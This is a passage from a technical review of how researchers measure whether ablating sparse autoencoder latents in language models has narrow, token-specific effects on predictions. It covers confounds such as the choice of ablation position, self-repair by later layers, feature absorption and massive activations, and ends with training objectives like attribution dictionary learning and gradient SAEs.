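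About a quarter of Gemma-2 latents passed, but this share depends heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng found no natural cutoff on any of the three criteria, so they used the median values from a layer two thirds of the way through each model. For Gemma-2-9B, an average of 26% of latents across layers pass with the median cutoffs, compared with 50% at the 25th percentile and 10% at the 75th.

The pattern across layers is more robust, and depends on the model. In Gemma, passing latents are common in the first and last layers and less common in between. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none pass in the early layers, but over half do in the last. Many early Llama latents match the embeddings of tokens the model reads, but not the unembedding vectors that score its predictions. (Unlike Gemma, Llama-3.1-8B has separate vectors for the two purposes.)

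This may explain an odd result from Cho and colleagues. After each ablation, they applied the logit lens at the same layer and checked whether the target token's rank stayed within twice its previous value. It did for 96–98% of latents in the two Llama-type models, compared with 62–71% in the Gemma-2 models. They interpret this as redundancy, with other latents making up for the missing one. But they had selected the latents by input embeddings, and the logit lens uses the unembedding vectors. In Llama, removing a vector that points towards a token's embedding may hardly move that token in the logit lens, even if no other latent represents it. (GemmaScope SAEs on Gemma-3-1B gave 91%, which this doesn't explain.)

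To test their selection, Liu and Deng ablated up to 100 passing latents at each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. For each latent, they took the text on which it was most active, cut it off at the position of peak activation, and recorded the next-token logit of the latent's top-scoring token. They also ablated a control latent for each passing one. The control failed all three criteria, was active at the same position, and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length.

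Across the 16 layers, the median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 logits for the passing latents and from 0.02 to 0.12 for the controls. The passing latent had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. An ablation that lowers a logit by 7.1 divides the token's odds by about 1,200.

They are also much larger than those in Cho and colleagues' experiment. At layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B, Liu and Deng's median is 7.1, while Cho and colleagues' mean drop is 0.40. The two teams chose latents differently, but a more obvious difference is that Liu and Deng measured only at the peak activation, while Cho and colleagues averaged over the positions where a latent was active. (The next section looks at how much the choice of position matters.)

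Another weakness is that Liu and Deng matched the controls to the passing latents on the length of the decoder direction but not on activation. Cho and colleagues describe GemmaScope decoder directions as having unit length. If so, matching the length makes no difference for Gemma. The passing latent is at its peak activation while the control merely happens to be active, so the control edit is probably much smaller. The comparison also favours the passing latent because the recorded token is that latent's top token, not the control's.

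The KL divergence removes the second of these problems because it covers the whole vocabulary. If the controls had strong effects on other tokens, their KL would be comparable to that of the passing latents. It was far lower (medians of 0.0001–0.005 against 0.02–0.38), so ablating a control hardly changed the prediction. Liu and Deng therefore compared strong effects with weak ones, and we can't tell from their comparison which were narrower.

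The KL could say something about localisation if we also knew how likely the top token was before the ablation. Suppose an ablation changes only that token's logit, by Δ, and the token's original probability is p. From the formula given earlier,

KL = log(1 − p + p exp(Δ)) − pΔ

At layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B, the median logit change was 7.1 and the median KL was 0.38. A change of Δ = −7.1 to a single token with an original probability of 6% would be enough to produce that KL, so the effect could be extremely narrow. If the token started at 0.1%, its change would contribute only 0.006, and almost all of the KL would have to come from changes to other tokens. These medians need not come from the same latent, so this is only an illustration. Liu and Deng don't report the original probabilities, but one could calculate the token's share of the KL for each latent from the same forward passes.

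Noël's results also suggest that latents with strong direct effects on the logits tend to change the model's predictions more when ablated. He estimated how much a decoder direction's direct contribution to the logits varies across tokens, and this correlated at 0.375 with the KL from ablation in a GemmaScope SAE. The latent with the largest KL promotes the letter "k", and its KL was 12 times the next largest. Such a latent may be both strong and narrow, though KL alone can't show that it is narrow. The correlation was also weaker in later layers (0.09, against 0.35 in earlier ones), whereas one would expect it to be stronger there if direct effects explained it.

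Many latents that fail Liu and Deng's test may act through attention, so failing it doesn't show that a latent has broad effects. Liu and Deng identified latents whose decoder directions should strongly influence an attention head's weights in the next layer, then ablated them. The change in the targeted attention weights was typically 43–2,161 times as large as for controls when the latent affected which positions a given position attends to, and 9–37 times as large when it affected how much attention a position receives. These controls also matched only the length of the decoder direction. They measured attention but not logits in this experiment, so we don't know whether such latents change a few predictions or thousands.

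### The same latent in different contexts

All the scores discussed so far describe an effect in one context, or an average over several. Hoang and colleagues instead ask whether a latent has the same effect every time. They ablated latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts each and computed the effect on every logit, using the SAE's unedited reconstruction as the baseline. They then scaled each effect vector to length 1, which removes its strength, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts:

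consistency = mean over contexts a ≠ b of (Δₐ · Δ_b) / (‖Δₐ‖ ‖Δ_b‖)

The result is 1 if the ablation always changes the logits in the same proportions. If the effects don't all share one direction, further tests check whether a few directions can describe them all.

Consistency and localisation are separate properties. Here are four invented latents, each ablated in 64 contexts with GPT-2 small's vocabulary:

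| Effect of the ablation | Effective number of tokens in each context | Effective number after averaging the effect vectors | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the same token every time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowers a different token every time | 1 | 64 | 0 |
| Changes every logit, in the same Gaussian pattern every time | 32,000 | 32,000 | 1 |
| Changes every logit, in a new Gaussian pattern every time | 32,000 | 32,000 | about 0 |

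The second latent could be a copying latent. A person could summarise it with a rule such as "repeats the word that came next last time", but not with a list of tokens. The third has the same broad effect in every context, as a latent for formal writing might. To tell the second latent from the fourth, one has to compute the localisation score in each context before averaging.

Hoang and colleagues call latents tied to fixed information "value-like" and latents that support an operation "pointer-like". The value-like latents came from the RAVEL test, where they helped to change a city's country. To find pointer-like latents, the researchers used four tasks, including copying a word and applying a made-up rule, and looked for latents active at the final token in at least 90% of a task's examples, even though the correct answers varied. One of these tasks, translating words, also relies on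 stored knowledge.

The pointer-like latents clearly affect the model's accuracy. In a task where the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to groups of words, ablating nine pointer-like latents together in a TopK SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%. Ablating nine other latents with similar activations reduced it only to 94% on average.

But the selected latents rarely had consistent effects. There were 239 selections across the four tasks and three SAEs, with some latents selected for more than one task. In 159 of these, the effects fitted none of the patterns that Hoang and colleagues tested for. Another 74 had diffuse effects, meaning that no small set of directions described them. Only three always pushed the logits in roughly one direction, and another three had effects that a few directions could describe.

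Value-like latents more often had effects that needed only a few directions. Among value-like latents with at least eight usable contexts, 14% had such effects in a ReLU SAE, 36% in a TopK SAE and 30% in a Matryoshka SAE (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). Only 25 of more than 10,000 latents had an effect with a single consistent direction. So one list of promoted tokens will usually be an incomplete description, even for a latent tied to a fact.

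Hoang and colleagues point out that the diffuse effects of pointer-like latents are expected if these latents promote different words in different prompts. However, broad effects that vary unpredictably would look the same. The second and fourth latents in the table above differ in this way, and the study doesn't report a score that separates them. Such a score would be easy to add, because for each context they kept a vector of 2,304 numbers from just before the unembedding. Multiplying this vector by the unembedding matrix gives the full list of logit changes, from which one can calculate ablation sparsity.

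Small changes to many tokens also affect consistency. In the earlier example, ten tokens move by 5 logits and all the others by 0.05. If the ten tokens were different in every context but the small changes stayed the same, the consistency would be about 0.33, even though the contexts would share none of their main tokens. The formula also doesn't subtract the median from the logit changes, so a constant shift would count as agreement even though the softmax cancels it. Both problems make effects look more consistent than they are, which makes it more striking that Hoang and colleagues found so few consistent latents.

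The comparison between the two kinds of latent is less secure, because the value-like latents came from prompts about cities, while most of the pointer-like ones came from prompts with random words or invented terms. More varied prompts would probably produce more varied effects for any latent, so measuring how much of the difference is due to the latents themselves would require ablating both kinds on the same text.

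## How measurement choices change the score

A latent may be active at a hundred positions in a test corpus, and ablating it can have a different effect at each. Researchers often pick the position where its activation is highest, as Liu and Deng did, reasoning that a unit's strongest response best shows what it does. Noël points out that this position depends on the SAE's encoder as well as on the language model, so a researcher comparing two SAEs may test their versions of the same latent on different words without noticing.

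### Own positions and shared positions

To see how often this happens, Noël paired latents with similar decoder directions across six of Google's SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The paired latents had their highest activation at the same position in only 30–48% of cases, depending on which two SAEs he compared. For near-duplicates, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, the figure was 60% in one comparison and 52% in another.

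Released SAEs differ in width and sparsity, so this doesn't show how much of a difference in measured effects comes from the position. Noël therefore trained six TopK SAEs from the same random initialisation, so that latent 500, for example, started with the same direction in all six. One was a standard SAE, and each of the others changed one setting. Two kept the decoder directions close to their starting values, at different strengths. One used a learning rate ten times lower, one used a k of 41 instead of 82, and one saw the training text in a different order. He trained one such set of six for Gemma-2-2B and another for Gemma-3-1B.

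On a corpus of 384 sequences, any two of the Gemma-2-2B SAEs agreed on the position of highest activation for 13.9% of latents. Picking at random among the positions where each latent was active would give 3.5%. Agreement fell as the corpus grew, from 18.1% with a quarter of the text to 10.0% with four times as much, because more text added positions where the highest activation could occur.

Noël then ablated the same latents in all six SAEs, at up to six positions each, and recorded the KL divergence. In one version, he used the positions where the latent was most active in each SAE. In the other, he used the same positions for all six SAEs, preferring those where the latent was strongly active in every one.

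The quantity of interest is how far the SAEs disagree about which latents have strong effects. For example, if latent X has a KL of 0.1 in one SAE and 0.2 in another, while latent Y has 0.2 and 0.1, then all the variance is disagreement of this kind. Its share of the total variance was:

| Model | Latents | Own positions | Shared positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 93 | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 53 | 11.9% | 2.4% |

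Both columns use the same latents, so most of the apparent disagreement between the SAEs came from measuring them at different positions. The 0.0% means "too small to detect", because the method sets negative estimates to zero. The rule for choosing shared positions might favour tokens on which the SAEs already agree. Noël also tried a rule that drew candidates from every SAE's own strongest positions. It again gave 0.0% for Gemma-2-2B, but 6.3% for Gemma-3-1B, so the smaller model's result partly depends on the rule.

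Position also matters a lot within a single SAE. In an earlier run on Gemma-2-2B, with 96 sequences and each SAE's own positions, differences between positions for the same latent in the same SAE made up 67.4% of the variance, while differences between latents made up 16.9%. All the positions were among a latent's six strongest, so the spread isn't just a contrast between strong and weak activations. Noël could not explain the spread, as activation size, activation rank and place in the sequence together accounted for 0.5% of it.

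He lists several limits. Both models are from the Gemma family, and he trained his SAEs on 12 million tokens, whereas Google trained its SAEs on billions. The comparison at shared positions covers only latents that were active at a common position in all six SAEs, which was 55% of those he evaluated in Gemma-2-2B and 35% in Gemma-3-1B. He also withdrew five claims during the project. One of them, which he drew from the own-position numbers in an earlier version of the paper, was that causal importance is not a property of the latent. He retracted it after controlling for position. He says that every mechanism that held up on 96 sequences had failed by 384.

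### Edit size and the first token

Ablating a strongly active latent removes a longer vector than ablating a weakly active one. In one SAE that Noël examined, the median length of the removed vector was 3.6 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.8 for the most frequent tenth. He compared the rarest latents with equally rare ones from an untrained SAE with random directions. By raw KL, the trained latents had about 0.68 times the effect of the random ones. When he divided each KL from the same ablations by the length of the removed vector, the trained latents had 1.69 times the effect. Both results were statistically significant.

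Dividing the KL by the edit's length doesn't fully remove the effect of the edit's size. For small edits, the KL grows with the square of the length, so doubling the length still doubles the KL per unit length. Dividing by the squared length would be a more natural correction, and would presumably favour the trained latents even more.

Special tokens cause a different problem. Gemma reads a marker at the start of every sequence, where the residual stream is unlike that at any other position. Including this position lowered a released SAE's explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5. A negative value means that the reconstruction is worse than always guessing the average. Noël says that how special tokens are handled can reverse a comparison, but this evidence is about reconstruction, and he doesn't give an ablation score with and without the marker.

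Noël also checked what five papers report about such choices: those by Bricken, Marks, Gao and Cho and their colleagues, and the 2024 study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues. In the sections he reviewed, only Templeton and colleagues gave a position, a single hand-picked token, and none of the papers described correcting for the size of the edit. He stresses that the experiments may have included controls that the papers don't mention. The papers with these gaps also follow quite different practices. Cho and colleagues average over active positions, which is safer than using one token, although the set of positions still depends on the SAE.

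### What this implies for localisation

All of Noël's variance results use KL divergence, which measures the strength of an effect, so we can only infer whether localisation scores are equally affected. The answer seems to differ between the problems.

The size of the edit should matter much less. Ablation sparsity does not depend on scale, so small edits could not produce the reversal from 0.68 to 1.69.

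Position is harder to rule out as an influence on ablation sparsity, although part of the variation seen in KL should disappear because ablation sparsity ignores probabilities. Suppose an ablation lowers one token's logit by 1 and changes nothing else. If the token had a probability of 50%, the KL is 0.12. If it had a probability of 1%, the KL is 0.0037, about 33 times smaller. Ablation sparsity is the same in both cases. Noël's three variables did not include the model's confidence, so it could account for some of his 67.4%.

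But the set of affected tokens can also change with position. Gao and colleagues' latent for quoted text raises the logits of closing quotation marks. If we ablate it two words before the quotation could end, the 16 recorded positions include the place where the mark is likely. If we ablate it early in a long quotation, they may not, and we then record mostly small background changes in the logits, which score as broad. I therefore expect localisation scores to vary less across positions than KL does, but still enough to matter when comparing SAEs. Nobody seems to have measured this, though it would need no new method because the ablations in Noël's design already produce the logits.

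### Later layers respond to the ablation

Even at a well-chosen position, the measured change combines the latent's own contribution with later layers' response to its removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating one attention layer caused another layer to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024) showed in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that this also happens with individual attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average, but it varied widely across tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution.

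These experiments used heads and layers, not SAE latents. But a later layer receives only the sum of everything in the residual stream, so it should respond the same way to a missing vector whichever component the vector came from.

Part of the repair comes from the normalisation before the unembedding, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a component usually shortens the vector, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains gets scaled up. If nothing else reacts, the logit change for token i is

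Δᵢ = (S/S′ − 1) × (old logit of i) + (S/S′) × (direct change in i)

The first term is a problem for localisation scores because it changes nearly every logit in the vocabulary. Suppose a latent directly moves ten of GPT-2 small's tokens by 5 logits and no others, for an ablation sparsity of 0.02%. Now let S/S′ be 1.02, and suppose that the original logits have a roughly Gaussian spread with a standard deviation of 2.5. The rescaling adds background changes with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the score rises to about 22%. Subtracting the median doesn't help, because these changes differ from token to token. (The example is invented, but Rushing and Nanda mention 1.02 as a ratio that is already large enough to cause self-repair.)

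The rescaling is a real consequence of the ablation and makes the model slightly more confident in whatever it was already predicting, but it is little evidence of which words the latent promotes. Also computing the score with S frozen at its original value separates the effect of rescaling from the latent's effect on particular words. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalisation or avoiding zero ablation, which changed the length of the residual stream the most in their tests.

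They estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but warn that this is only a rough guide. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, attribute 4.5% or less of the compensation they audited to normalisation. The first percentage is relative to a head's direct effect and the second to the compensation by selected later components, so they don't strictly contradict each other.

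The other mechanism Rushing and Nanda describe is anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a token's logit, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Ablation sparsity wouldn't change if later layers cancelled 70% of every effect a latent has, but it would if they cancelled 70% of only the largest effects. In the running example from earlier sections, ten tokens move by 5 logits, the rest move by 0.05, and the score is 35%. If later layers reduce the ten large changes to 1.5 logits and leave the rest alone, the score rises to 86%. Selective self-repair can therefore make a latent with a clear, narrow effect look as though it affects everything. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers push down the most likely token in particular, which suggests that repair may well be selective.

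Ahmad and colleagues argue that these later components oppose the earlier component all the time, rather than switching on as backups when it fails, and that ablation only removes what they were opposing. In four language models judging whether statements were true, they gradually moved one or two key neurons from their values on a statement to their values on its opposite. They tracked 81 later neurons and other directions, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for "true" and "false". The contributions of 68 of these to the verdict changed roughly linearly with the key neurons' signal, with 52 opposing the key neurons and 16 reinforcing them.

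Zero, mean and resample ablation (which substitutes a value from other text) move a latent's activation by different distances along the same line, and these distances vary from prompt to prompt. If the effect on predictions is roughly proportional to the distance, removing half of a latent's contribution should halve the whole effect vector and leave its localisation score almost unchanged. This is easy to check alongside the full ablation. A large difference between the two scores would mean that the model's response is nonlinear and that the score depends on the replacement value.

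### Splitting and absorption

An SAE may also split one concept among several latents, in which case ablating one of them doesn't show how the model uses the whole concept. Chanin and colleagues found a simple case in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, where one latent responds to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". Ablating either latent on the words it responds to gives a reasonable picture of that latent's effect, but not of the model's whole representation of the letter.

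Absorption is harder to notice. In the earlier example, the latent for "starts with S" does not activate on "short", and the latent for "short" represents the first letter instead. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy setting with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 became inactive whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 learned the sum of both directions. This follows from the sparsity penalty, which is lower when one active latent represents both features.

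Absorption should make specific latents look broader than the concepts they are named after. Suppose that "starts with S" affects 20 tokens and the meaning of "short" affects 10 others, all equally. Ablating a "short" latent that has absorbed "starts with S" then gives an effective number of 30. Someone who knows it only as the "short" latent would treat the effects on the other 20 tokens as side effects. The general "starts with S" latent still scores 20, but only because the measurement leaves out the words where it is inactive.

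Two latents can also have nearly the same direction and be active together. Ablating one then removes only part of their shared contribution, but for small edits the pattern of changes in the model's predictions is the same, so this should distort measured strength more than localisation. The evidence that it distorts strength is mixed. In a released SAE, Noël found that latents with a close neighbour had slightly larger effects (a correlation of 0.22), although redundancy should make them smaller. He found no clear relationship in the SAEs he trained.

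### Latents that cancel each other

Massive activations cause the most extreme distortion. These are unusually large values that many language models produce in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first token of a text, which receives attention by default. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that, because of these values, a single direction accounts for 70–99.9% of the variance of the residual stream in the middle layers of the ten models studied.

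An SAE could represent this direction with one latent, but TopK training gives it no reason to. Call the direction v, let u be perpendicular to it, and consider two latents with decoder directions

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

If both have an activation of a/(2 cos θ), the parts along u cancel and the sum is exactly a·v. This works for any angle θ below 90° and any u perpendicular to v. There are therefore infinitely many equally good solutions, and each training run may reach a different one.

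With θ at 80°, ablating only one of the two latents removes a vector 2.9 times as long as a·v, the whole signal that the pair was representing. Almost all of the removed vector lies along u, where the original activation had no component. Ablating both latents removes only a·v. The effect of ablating one latent here reflects how the SAE happened to split the signal, and is very weak evidence about the language model.

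This seems to be common among the latents with the strongest effects. Delisle and Tan ranked the latents of TopK SAEs by how much ablating each one raised the loss. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart (a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in an SAE trained from another random seed. About 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents would lack one. Removing just the part of each top latent's contribution that was perpendicular to the dominant direction reproduced 97.5% of the total damage. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance, around nine in ten of the top 50 had a counterpart.

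It also means that one can't add up single ablations. Delisle and Tan ablated the top 50 latents of an SAE for the model Qwen-2.5-7B one at a time and then all together:

| Part removed | Sum of 50 separate ablations | One joint ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| Only the part along the dominant direction | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| Only the perpendicular part | 5.07 | 1.98 |

The numbers are increases in loss per predicted token. The totals in the top row nearly match, but they have different causes. In the separate case, almost all of the increase comes from broken cancellation, while in the joint case most of it comes from losing the dominant direction. Ahmad and colleagues also found non-additive effects. When they slightly weakened two key neurons at the same time, later components responded by more than the sum of their responses to weakening each neuron alone.

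These results complicate the earlier argument that zero is an ordinary value for a latent because most latents are inactive on most tokens. The argument holds for a latent considered alone, but when two latents always cancel, one is never active while the other is at zero in normal operation. Delisle and Tan also tested replacement values in GPT-2. With mean ablation, only 4% of the top 50 latents recurred across seeds, similar to the 5.5% with zero ablation. When they replaced each active value with another active value of the same latent, 83% recurred. In Pythia-1.4B, the same change raised the figure to only 27.5%, so it doesn't solve the problem in every model.

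Delisle and Tan measured loss, so we again have to infer the effect on localisation scores. Ablating one of these latents leaves a long, unfamiliar vector at a token that many attention heads attend to, so I expect broad effects at many positions. Only about 1% of an SAE's latents belong to this group, but on tokens with massive activations they take up about 63 of the 64 active slots in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Their influence on the overall score therefore depends on the sampling. If one draws positions evenly from 64-token contexts, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, first tokens make up 1.6% of the sample. Even if every ablation there scored 64%, first tokens would add only one percentage point to the average. If one instead ranks latents by effect and scores the top 50, these latents could determine the whole result.

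Gao and colleagues' SAEs are probably less affected, because they centre and normalise each token's activations before encoding them. Delisle and Tan found that the dominant direction hid little of these SAEs' reconstruction error when they measured the error in the normalised space. For other SAEs, dropping the first token may not be enough. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A more reliable fix for an existing SAE is to exclude latents whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. This removed at most 4% of latents in any model, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 then recurred across seeds.

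### Whether the effect carries over to another SAE

A recurring decoder direction doesn't guarantee a recurring effect, since two latents can point the same way and be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects themselves, using the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each latent he found the best match in an SAE trained from another seed, ablated the two separately, and computed

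error = ‖second effect − first effect‖² / ‖first effect‖²

over everything the encoder outputs. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. An effect in exactly the right direction but half the size would just pass.

In three settings with 2,560 matched pairs each, 12%, 41% and 70% of the pairs passed. No pair passed when one of the SAEs had random decoder directions, so the passes are not an artifact of the test. The lowest pass rate was at layer 6 of DINOv2, where the SAEs had 552 active latents per image patch, compared with 76 in the setting with the highest pass rate. The layer and the SAE's width also differed, so the number of active latents may not be the reason. At layer 6, 512 pairs had encoder and decoder directions that both matched well, but only 304 of them passed. A weighted combination of all the second SAE's latents passed in 345 cases, only slightly more than the single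 best match, so splitting doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the failures.

Li could predict nearly all the outcomes without running the later layers, by checking whether the two latents added similar vectors at the layer he edited. He devised this rule after seeing the main results, and it was wrong for 23–34 pairs in each setting. Most failures therefore arise in the SAEs, before later layers can amplify a small difference.

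Nobody has yet run this test on language models, and passing it would not guarantee similar localisation scores. Suppose one latent moves ten of GPT-2 small's tokens by 5 logits and nothing else, and its match does the same but also moves every other token by 0.03. The error is 0.18, so the pair passes easily, yet their ablation sparsities are 0.02% and 16%. Conversely, two latents that each affect a single, different token have the same score despite having completely different effects. Supporting a claim that a latent's localisation is a fact about the model therefore requires comparing both effects and scores.

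### What a reported score should state

Noël ends with a short protocol for ablation results, asking for the position, a correction for edit size, the removal of special tokens, and the range of results across reasonable ways of training the SAE. A localisation score needs a somewhat different list:

- The positions ablated, how the researcher chose them, and how many there were per latent. Comparisons between SAEs should use shared positions.
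- Whether the sample includes first tokens and other special tokens, and what happens to the score without them.
- The edit itself: the replacement value, whether the reconstruction error stays in, and whether the normalisation factor was free to change.
- The number of later positions recorded, with a separate score for the ablated position alone.
- The readout (logits or probabilities), the formula, and the zero point.
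- The strength of each effect, such as its KL. This lets readers discard scores that come mostly from rounding error.
- The same score for random directions with edits of the same length, at the same layer and positions.
- The distribution over latents as well as the average. In samples of 300 latents from nine released SAEs, Noël found that the top 5% accounted for 36–73% of the total KL, and a few very broad latents could dominate an average localisation score in the same way.
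- How many latents align with the dominant direction of the activations, and the score without them.
- Results from at least one more SAE with a different seed, including whether matched latents affect the same tokens.

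## Training autoencoders on downstream effects

Ordinary SAE training includes no term for the model's predictions, so any localisation of a latent's effect on them is a by-product. Several newer methods train on the predictions or on the next layer's latents, but none seems to penalise the spread of a latent's effect over tokens. These methods encourage other properties, which can hold without localisation. Gao and colleagues use ablation sparsity only to evaluate finished SAEs.

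### Sparse rows and sparse columns

The table of effects from the start of the report has latents as rows and tokens as columns. Here, each cell gives the amount by which ablating the latent lowers the token's logit. A localised effect is a sparse row, whereas the attribution sparsity that Olah and colleagues wanted is closer to a sparse column.

Here are three invented tables. The three tokens represent a large vocabulary in which each latent's median effect is zero, so the entries don't need centring.

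| Table A | "cat" | "dog" | "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

| Table B | "cat" | "dog" | "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Latent 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

| Table C | "cat" | "dog" | "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In table A, every latent affects a single token, so the rows are as sparse as possible, but the "cat" column depends on all three latents. In table B, each column depends on only one latent, but the same latent affects every token. Table C has sparse rows and sparse columns.

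The absolute values sum to 6 in all three tables, so a penalty on that sum doesn't favour any of them. Tables B and C also have the same column totals. If effects add up, the three latents together make the same contribution to the prediction in both. But table B needs only one active latent and table C needs three, so a limit on the number of active latents favours B, the table with the broad effect. The same pressure produces absorption, and it applies whenever several narrow latents always occur together.

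(Each table describes a single position in a text, because a latent's effects usually change with the context, as Hoang and colleagues found.)

### The cost of optimising ablation sparsity

Adding the ablation sparsity score to the training loss could produce sparse rows, but it would require many ablations. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens, so with 32 active latents per token, each context would require 2,048 ablations. Training on 100 million tokens with the full objective would require 3.2 billion. Each ablation takes a forward pass through the later layers and a backward pass to calculate how the SAE's weights should change. Ordinary SAE training needs only one forward pass of the language model per context and no backward pass through it.

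Memory is also a problem. With 16 recorded positions, one effect vector for GPT-2 small has 804,112 entries and takes about 3.2 MB at standard precision. The effect vectors for a single context would take 6.6 GB, and the backward passes would need more memory for their intermediate results.

Ablating one randomly chosen latent per context instead would reduce the total to about 1.6 million ablations. For an SAE with 32,768 latents, that gives each latent 48 noisy measurements over the whole of training. The quantity being measured would also change during training because, as Noël stresses, the SAE itself determines where its latents are active. Training could lower the average score by making a latent inactive wherever its effect is broad, without narrowing the effect anywhere.

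A gradient estimate avoids the ablations, but it has to be the right gradient. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, the matrix whose entries give the rate at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the residual stream vector x. The estimated effect vector for ablating latent j is

Δ ≈ −z_j J d_j

where z_j is the latent's activation and d_j its decoder direction. For GPT-2 small, J has 50,257 × 768 entries, or about 39 million, for each pair of an edited position and a recorded one. Forward-mode differentiation avoids computing J but, as before, needs one pass per latent.

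The gradient of the model's loss is much cheaper because it compresses J into 768 numbers. If p is the list of predicted probabilities and e has a 1 for the token that came next and 0 elsewhere, then

g = Jᵀ(p − e)

and a latent's attribution is z_j (d_j · g). This is a weighted sum along the latent's row of the table, and a sum can be zero when its terms are not. Suppose that three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and the first one comes next. A latent that adds 0.2 to the second token's logit and subtracts 0.2 from the third's has an attribution of exactly zero, though it affects two of the three tokens.

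In principle, the L1 and L2 norms of a latent's effect vector could be estimated without computing a separate gradient for each of the 50,257 logits. Each logit is multiplied by a random number, the results are added up, and one backward pass is run on the total. This gives a random combination of the entries in the effect vector, for every latent at every position at once. With Gaussian random numbers, the average square over many draws estimates L2 squared. With Cauchy random numbers, the median absolute value estimates L1, with a typical error of about 16% after 100 draws. Two hundred backward passes per context would then be enough to estimate both, however many latents are active. That is still a lot of compute, the estimates leave out the median-centring step, and it's unclear whether such noisy scores would be useful for training.

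Penalising the spread of the direct logit weights would take far less compute, but it would make the most sense near the end of the model, where Gao and colleagues found that SAEs were worse in other ways.

### Attribution dictionary learning

The note by Olah and colleagues in Anthropic's April 2024 updates proposes using the cheap gradient, g, in a loss with four terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_j + α Σ |z_j (Dᵀg)_j| + β |(x − x̂) · g|

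The first two terms are the usual reconstruction error and activation penalty. The third penalises the absolute attributions of the latents. The fourth penalises attribution that the latents leave unexplained. Without it, the SAE could lower the third term by leaving the most influential part of x out of the reconstruction.

Dᵀg in the third term is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the latents. It follows from the chain rule. Raising z_j by a small amount moves the reconstruction along d_j, and g gives the rate at which the loss changes with each coordinate, so the rate for the latent is the dot product d_j · g. Stacking these products for all latents gives the transpose of the decoder matrix times g. The training procedure is therefore simple:

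1. Run the language model on a text, backpropagate its loss once, and save x and g at every position.
2. Encode x to get the activations z, and decode them to get x̂.
3. Multiply g by Dᵀ to get the gradient for every latent.
4. Compute the four terms and update the SAE, treating g as a constant.

This needs one backward pass per text and twice the storage for the training data, which is far less than thousands of ablations.

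Since activations are never negative, the second and third terms combine into

Σ z_j (λ + α |d_j · g|)

This is the ordinary activation penalty with a different coefficient for each latent and token. The coefficient is larger for latents whose directions matter more to the loss on that token.

The third term may not make the columns sparse, because on a single token it discourages cancellation between latents but doesn't directly favour a smaller number of them. Suppose the latents' attributions on one token must add up to −3, the total to be explained. The penalty is 3α whether three latents have −1 each or one has −3 and the other two have 0. It is higher only if attributions cancel, as with −4 and +1, which give a penalty of 5α.

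It does even less for rows. Suppose that the model's probabilities are accurate, so that each token comes next as often as the model predicts. If c_i is the latent's contribution to token i's logit and c̄ the probability-weighted average of these contributions, the latent's expected absolute attribution is

sum over i of p_i |c_i − c̄|

If a latent adds 1 to the logit of a single token with a probability of 10%, its expected absolute attribution is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The value is the same if the latent adds 1 to the logits of a thousand tokens whose probabilities sum to 10%. The penalty therefore depends on the total probability of the affected tokens, not on how many there are.

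Olah and colleagues tried the loss briefly on a one-layer transformer. At first glance the features seemed about as good as normal ones, but they don't consider this at all conclusive. They give no numbers and no measurement of how widely the latents affected the logits. A one-layer model is also an easy test, because there is so little computation between the latents and the output. They offer the idea to anyone who wants to pursue it.

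### Gradient SAEs

Olmo and colleagues took up the idea that features are both representations and actions, but used the gradient in the opposite way. Their gradient SAE (g-SAE) changes how a TopK SAE chooses its k active latents. It ranks them by

z_j (1 + β |d_j · g|)

and keeps the k highest. The chosen latents keep their original activations z_j, and the training loss is still just the reconstruction error. Where Olah and colleagues' loss makes a latent more expensive to use when it has a strong influence on the model's loss, the g-SAE gives that latent priority.

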